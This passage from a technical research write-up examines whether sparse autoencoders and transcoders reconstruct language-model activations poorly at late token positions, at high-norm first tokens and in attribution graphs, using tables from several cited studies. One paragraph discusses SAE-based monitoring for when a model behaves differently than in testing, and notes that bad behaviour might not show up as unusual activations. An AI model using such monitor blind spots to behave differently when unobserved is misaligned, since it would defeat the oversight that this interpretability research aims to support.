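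The content of later text is probably a bigger concern than its position. In the two models that Lubana and colleagues measured, both of which use rotary position embeddings, activations spread over more dimensions as the context grows. A dictionary trained on short contexts may therefore lack latents for some of what appears later. If so, I'd expect the error to rise gradually as the text introduces new material, without a sharp change at the training length.

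Unfamiliar activations can cause severe failures in a rotary model. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* trains one SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on individual tokens and another on the average activation over each turn of a conversation. The table gives each SAE's squared error divided by the mean squared length of the vectors.

| SAE trained on | Error on individual tokens | Error on turn averages |
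|---|---|---|
| Individual tokens | 0.162 | 0.355 |
| Turn averages | 1.799 | 0.097 |

Averaging removes much of the variation between tokens. The SAE trained on varied vectors reconstructs the averages moderately well, but the SAE trained on averages reconstructs individual tokens worse than an output of zero would. If activations also become more varied as a text goes on, an SAE trained on short contexts has the same kind of mismatch at later positions as the SAE trained on averages has on individual tokens. The difference between positions 100 and 1,000 is presumably much smaller than the difference between an average and a single token, so this result justifies measuring the effect but does not imply that reconstruction will collapse.

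### Training lengths and real contexts

Researchers usually train and evaluate dictionaries on texts much shorter than the model can process:

| Dictionaries | Context length | Longest context the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-2 small | 64 (training) | 1,024 |
| Bloom, GPT-2 small | 128 (training and evaluation) | 1,024 |
| Marks, Pythia-70M | up to 128 (training) | 2,048 |
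| Luo and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 256 (training) | 8,192 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 | 1,024 (evaluation) | 8,192 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 | 1,024 (evaluation) | about 32,000 or 128,000, depending on size |

The Gemma Scope evaluation used sequences one eighth as long as the context Gemma 2 accepts. McDougall and colleagues used the same length to evaluate Gemma Scope 2, which is less than 1% of the context the larger Gemma 3 models accept.

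The Gemma Scope curves rise early and then flatten or decline slightly, but they don't measure error at later positions, such as 5,000. A GPT-2-style collapse there seems unlikely because the models use rotary position embeddings.

Searches found no newer tests on long documents, chats or reasoning traces that report reconstruction error by position beyond the training length, though a few studies come close.

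*AdaptiveK* (2025) reports scores at six positions in Gemma 2 9B. Its SAE predicts how complex a text is and chooses the number of active latents accordingly.

| Position | Variance explained | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78.7% | 267 |
| 100 | 82.6% | 282 |
| 200 | 82.7% | 285 |
| 500 | 82.0% | 285 |
| 800 | 83.3% | 286 |
| 1,000 | 81.5% | 290 |

The scores are steady from position 100 onwards, and the number of active latents increases only slightly. But the training contexts had 1,024 tokens, so every position in the table lies within the training length.

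*Turn-Averaged SAEs* applies SAEs trained on chats to documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens. These documents are roughly 150 times as long as the average training example, but each example is a single turn, which can start well past position 1,000 if it comes late in a long conversation. On an investment document of 26,920 tokens, the ordinary token-level SAE found latents for stock advice and financial trading but none for macroeconomics. On a computer graphics paper of 30,023 tokens, it found latents for deep learning and academic writing but none for computer graphics.

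These omissions don't show that the SAE gets worse with length, because it made similar ones on short texts. For example, it found no latent for cars in a 351-token outline about car safety. The relevant latents it did find in the long documents are mild evidence against a complete collapse, because thousands of late tokens activating latents at random would probably have crowded out the relevant ones when the strengths were summed over the document. But the comparison shows only selected latents and gives no reconstruction error for the documents, so it could easily miss a moderate decline.

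Other work uses averages that can't show the effect. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), which uses SAEs to study how long latents stay active, each layer's score is an average over all positions in 300 samples from each collection of texts. The Gemma Scope developers tested SAEs on 1,024 replies written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. SAEs trained on the base model raised the loss almost as little as those trained on the chat model. This shows that the SAEs can handle a change in the kind of text, but the scores aren't broken down by position.

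### Checking a dictionary before using it

The training length is sometimes easy to find. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, lists a context size of 128 for Bloom's layer 0 SAE. If the training length isn't available, plotting L0 and squared error by position on a few dozen long texts should reveal a failure as large as the one in GPT-2. For a TopK dictionary, only the error curve can reveal it.

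When a dictionary does fail, the simplest remedy is to cut texts to the training length, but this removes the long-range context that a researcher may want to study. Training on longer contexts keeps that context but reduces the share of training data from early positions. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, the first 128 positions make up one eighth of the data. Bloom hoped that longer contexts might still improve reconstruction at those positions by making the SAE better in general.

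The failure also led to a discussion about using SAEs for safety, for example to detect when a model starts behaving differently than it did in testing. One commenter on Anders's results worried that SAEs that fail on slightly unfamiliar inputs would be least reliable when that happened. The reply was that unusual behaviour doesn't have to involve unusual activations, since a model could behave badly in a new situation while using latents that the SAE already reconstructs well. GPT-2's failure doesn't settle this disagreement because, at layer 0 at least, the unfamiliar part of the input is a position vector, which has nothing to do with what the text means or what the model is about to do.

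## Do transcoders show the same pattern?

Transcoders probably show the same pattern only in part. A transcoder reads its input after normalisation and predicts the output of a single MLP layer, so high-norm tokens should increase its error mainly at the few layers that create or remove the massive activations. This is a prediction from how the models work, because none of the transcoder studies discussed here reports reconstruction error by position. The evidence on position comes almost entirely from SAEs.

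### What a transcoder receives at a high-norm token

Dunefsky and colleagues, like McDougall and colleagues, use the MLP's normalised input. In Llama 2 7B, normalisation first scales every vector to a length of about 64, and learned weights then rescale its entries. The first step shrinks a first-token vector about 3,000 units long by a factor of nearly 50. An SAE on the residual stream would receive the same vector at full length.

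In most layers the target is also easy to learn, because all high-norm tokens enter the MLP as nearly the same vector and produce nearly the same output. A transcoder can learn that output almost as a constant. An SAE on the residual stream also has to reproduce the small text-specific part of the vector, which the first token's own prediction seems to depend on. Normalisation shrinks that part to almost nothing, so it barely affects the MLP's output.

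The exceptions are the layers that write the massive activation and the layers that cancel it. In Llama 2 7B, these are the second and 31st of 32 layers. There the transcoder must produce a target about 3,000 units long from an input of ordinary length. Pooled FVU then has the same weakness as for SAEs. If one output in a 1,024-token context has length 3,000 and the others have length 1, that one output accounts for 99.99% of the total squared length.

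Suppose a transcoder at the second layer makes the massive values 10% too small. The attention sinks should remain, because each later attention layer normalises the vector first, which would remove almost all of the difference. But the MLP that cancels the values also receives a normalised vector, so it would subtract the usual amount and leave an error of about 300 units. The first token's prediction would worsen most, similar to what happens with SAEs in GPT-2.

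A single transcoder latent might be enough to reproduce the massive activation that an MLP writes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied 13 open transcoders and found many latents that closely match a single MLP neuron. At high activations, such a neuron multiplies two linear functions of its input, which is also how the MLP in Llama 2 7B produces its massive values. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, latents that copy neurons supply almost none of the activity in early layers, where models write massive activations, but more than half of it from about the middle of the model onward. The low share in early layers doesn't rule out a single latent there that copies the right neuron.

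Gemma models may avoid much of the problem because they also normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. This limits how much larger one token's output vector can be than another's.

### What depends on the early layers

Delisle and Tan measured how much a model relies on a single MLP's contribution to the massive activation. They took the PC1 direction at each model's middle layer and chose the two earlier MLPs with the largest average output along it. They removed the PC1 component from one MLP's output at every token. In a further test, they also put the original PC1 component back at the middle layer. The table gives the model's loss for one of the two MLPs, with layers numbered from 0.

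| Model | Layer | Unchanged | PC1 removed | Removed, then restored at the middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 | 3.93 | 3.91 | 3.93 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3 | 3.15 | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4 | 2.97 | 3.21 | 3.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 2.60 | 10.91 | 10.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3 | 2.58 | 10.11 | 10.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Removing a random direction instead changed the loss by no more than 0.002. In Llama, removing one direction from one MLP's output raised the loss almost to 11.8, the loss from guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. Removing PC1 from the output of Llama's layer 10 had no effect.

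Restoring the component at the middle layer barely helps Llama or Qwen. By then about a dozen layers have run without it, presumably with no working attention sinks, and the later layers can't undo the damage.

A transcoder for layer 1 of Llama or layer 3 of Qwen must presumably reproduce this component well, but this is an inference, since Delisle and Tan edited the MLPs directly and did not splice in transcoders. Removing the whole component is also a more severe change than getting its size slightly wrong. The closest realistic case to full removal is a transcoder trained without high-norm tokens, which was not trained to produce such a large output. Splicing it in at every token could come close to removing the component, and so could raise the loss by far more than the 0.36 that a filtered SAE adds at Qwen's middle layer.

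GPT-2 is harder to explain because removing the variation along PC1 at its middle layer raises the loss by 0.8, yet removing either of the two MLPs' contributions does not raise it. Other layers may make up for a missing contribution. If so, one poor transcoder would raise GPT-2's loss only a little, but replacing all the early MLPs with transcoders at once could raise it a lot.

Dunefsky and colleagues report two latents in GPT-2 small whose activations changed substantially when transcoders replaced all the preceding MLPs. One, at layer 8, responds to semicolons in academic citations. On two short test prompts, its activation fell from 12.5 and 12.1 to 4.9 on both. The other should respond to "caught" in "He was caught" but hardly at all in "He caught the ball". On the second phrase, its activation rose from 0.8 to 9.0. These prompts are only a few tokens long, so large errors can build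 up even at positions where SAEs do best. The observations don't show whether the first token is responsible or whether ordinary errors accumulated over eight layers.

### Skip connections

A skip transcoder's linear map W adds one term to the usual output:

ŷ = Df(x) + c + Wx

McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders for Gemma 3 with and without this map and found that it lowers FVU at a given L0. Their scores leave out BOS, so the improvement comes from other tokens.

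A skip transcoder's linear path could carry part of a massive activation, but it would fit the whole activation poorly. In Llama 2 7B, the massive values grow with the square of the input's component along a particular direction. If the first token has a component of 1 and receives a value of 2,600, a token with a component of 0.1 should receive 26, but a linear map that is right for the first token would give it 260. A latent with a threshold could stay off for the second token and supply nearly all of the 2,600 for the first. So the latents would probably still have to produce most of the massive activation.

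### Several layers at once

A latent in a cross-layer transcoder can write to its own layer's MLP output and all later ones, so Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together by adding up their errors:

loss = Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + sparsity penalty

where yₗ is the output of the MLP in layer l. Without any rescaling, the layers with the longest outputs count most. These differences can be large, since Ameisen and colleagues found that the length of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially through their 18-layer model. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues therefore divide each layer's vectors by a constant of its own, chosen so that their mean squared length is 1.

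Rescaling each layer by a single constant balances the layers but not the tokens within a layer. In the earlier example, one output in 1,024 has length 3,000 and the rest have length 1. The mean squared length is about 8,790, so after rescaling, an ordinary output has a squared length of about 0.0001. Ordinary tokens at that layer would barely affect training unless the developer left out the high-norm token when calculating the constant and the loss.

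Delisle and Tan found a similar limit with *crosscoders*, which use one set of latents to reconstruct activations from several places. They trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B and measured what share of the 50 most important latents recurred in another training run. It was 2.7% with a common scale for both layers and 3.3% with separate scales. With PC1 bypass, it was 93%, and content FVU fell from 0.35 to 0.27. Crosscoders reconstruct the residual stream, where the massive values persist through most of the model, so a cross-layer transcoder should be less affected. But the result shows that rescaling whole layers does not remove the need to deal with PC1.

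A cross-layer transcoder could also have an advantage because the same latent could write the massive values at an early layer and the opposite values at the late layer that cancels them. If the latent's activation were 10% too low, both outputs would be 10% too small and the errors would cancel. With two separate transcoders, the errors would not be linked in this way. It is an open question whether trained cross-layer transcoders contain such latents.

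### Whether training includes the first token

Dunefsky and colleagues do not mention excluding BOS or the first position. They trained on 128-token contexts, so if they kept first tokens, these would make up about one in 128 training vectors.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base and excluded outlier tokens. In both training and evaluation, they dropped every token whose activation norm at any layer was more than 20 times the batch average. Almost all of the dropped tokens were the first in their sequence. A high norm at one layer removed the token from all layers, so every layer trained on the same tokens.

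Their scores therefore describe ordinary tokens, and they vary between layers. With 10 latents per layer, FVU is about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* instead shares 360 latents per token across all 36 layers. Layer 16 then uses about 14 latents and the last layer about one, and average FVU falls from 27.6% to 27.1%.

Zhuo and colleagues also tested a version that can move latents from easy tokens to hard ones within a training batch. Its FVU was 26.98% during training, compared with 27.07% on validation data for the version with a fixed budget per token. The small difference is a weak hint that no positions are much harder than others, but the first few positions are too small a share of the data to affect the average much.

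### What an attribution graph leaves out

Researchers use transcoders mainly to build *attribution graphs*, which trace how a model arrives at its output on one prompt. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the nodes are active latents, token embeddings, reconstruction errors and possible outputs, and the edges are the linear effects of one node on another. Ameisen and colleagues make these effects linear by holding the attention weights and normalisation factors at the original model's values for that prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues also hold attention fixed, but they make error nodes optional. Their search for important paths considers every earlier token, including the first.

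With fixed attention weights, a graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. This hides most of an attention sink's effect. Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 10% on a later token, whose value vector has length 1. Their contributions to the output have lengths 0.09 and 0.1, and the graph can show both. Without the sink, all of the weight would go to the later token, and its contribution would have length 1. No edge in the graph represents this 90% reduction.

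Ameisen and colleagues found the same limitation with an ordinary word. When they asked their model to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" had little influence on the answer in the graph. They suspect that "National" acts mostly by changing where other tokens attend.

If the transcoder fails to reconstruct the massive activation at the first token, an error node restores it, and the attention weights don't change. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show what produced the activation.

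The full replacement model has no such protection, because it adds no errors back and recalculates attention. Its most likely token still matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. If the original model depends on its massive activations as much as Llama does, a failure to reproduce them should have prevented these matches. The cross-layer transcoder may therefore reproduce the massive activations well, unless the evaluation kept the original MLP outputs at the first position.

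A graph-building tool could also leave out the latents and errors at the first position. This would lose little when the first token is BOS, but it could lose a lot when the first token is a word. In the prompt "Paris is the capital of", for example, the graph would omit the most important word, "Paris", even though later positions may use its meaning in the early layers, before the massive activation obscures it.

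The first position also has far more weight in graphs than in training. A typical prompt from Ameisen and colleagues is "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". In a prompt of about ten tokens, the first position is a tenth of the positions, compared with a thousandth in a 1,024-token training context. How a graph handles the first position can therefore change its score noticeably. For instance, leaving out a position with large errors would raise the replacement score without improving the transcoder. Zhuo and colleagues use this score to compare dictionaries, which is fair as long as every graph handles the first position the same way.

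### Error at later positions

The closest substitute for a transcoder's error curve by token position is the curve for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, which peaks at about the tenth token in Gemma 2 9B. Transcoders might follow the same curve because they also reconstruct the MLP's output, but they have to predict it from the MLP's input. If that prediction gets harder later in the text, their error could keep rising past that point.

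Transcoders for GPT-2 could also break down beyond their training length. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs on 128-token sequences, the same length used for the SAEs that fail after position 128, and tested them only up to that length. A transcoder doesn't have to reconstruct the position vector in its input, but an unfamiliar position vector could still activate the wrong latents.

Reconstruction error alone might also be misleading. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders for Gemma 3 4B with a simple alternative that keeps only the MLP's most active neurons and passes their output through a trained linear map. The alternative had much higher FVU than the transcoders but changed the model's predictions less, as measured by KL divergence. A position curve for transcoders would therefore be most useful if it showed both KL divergence and FVU.
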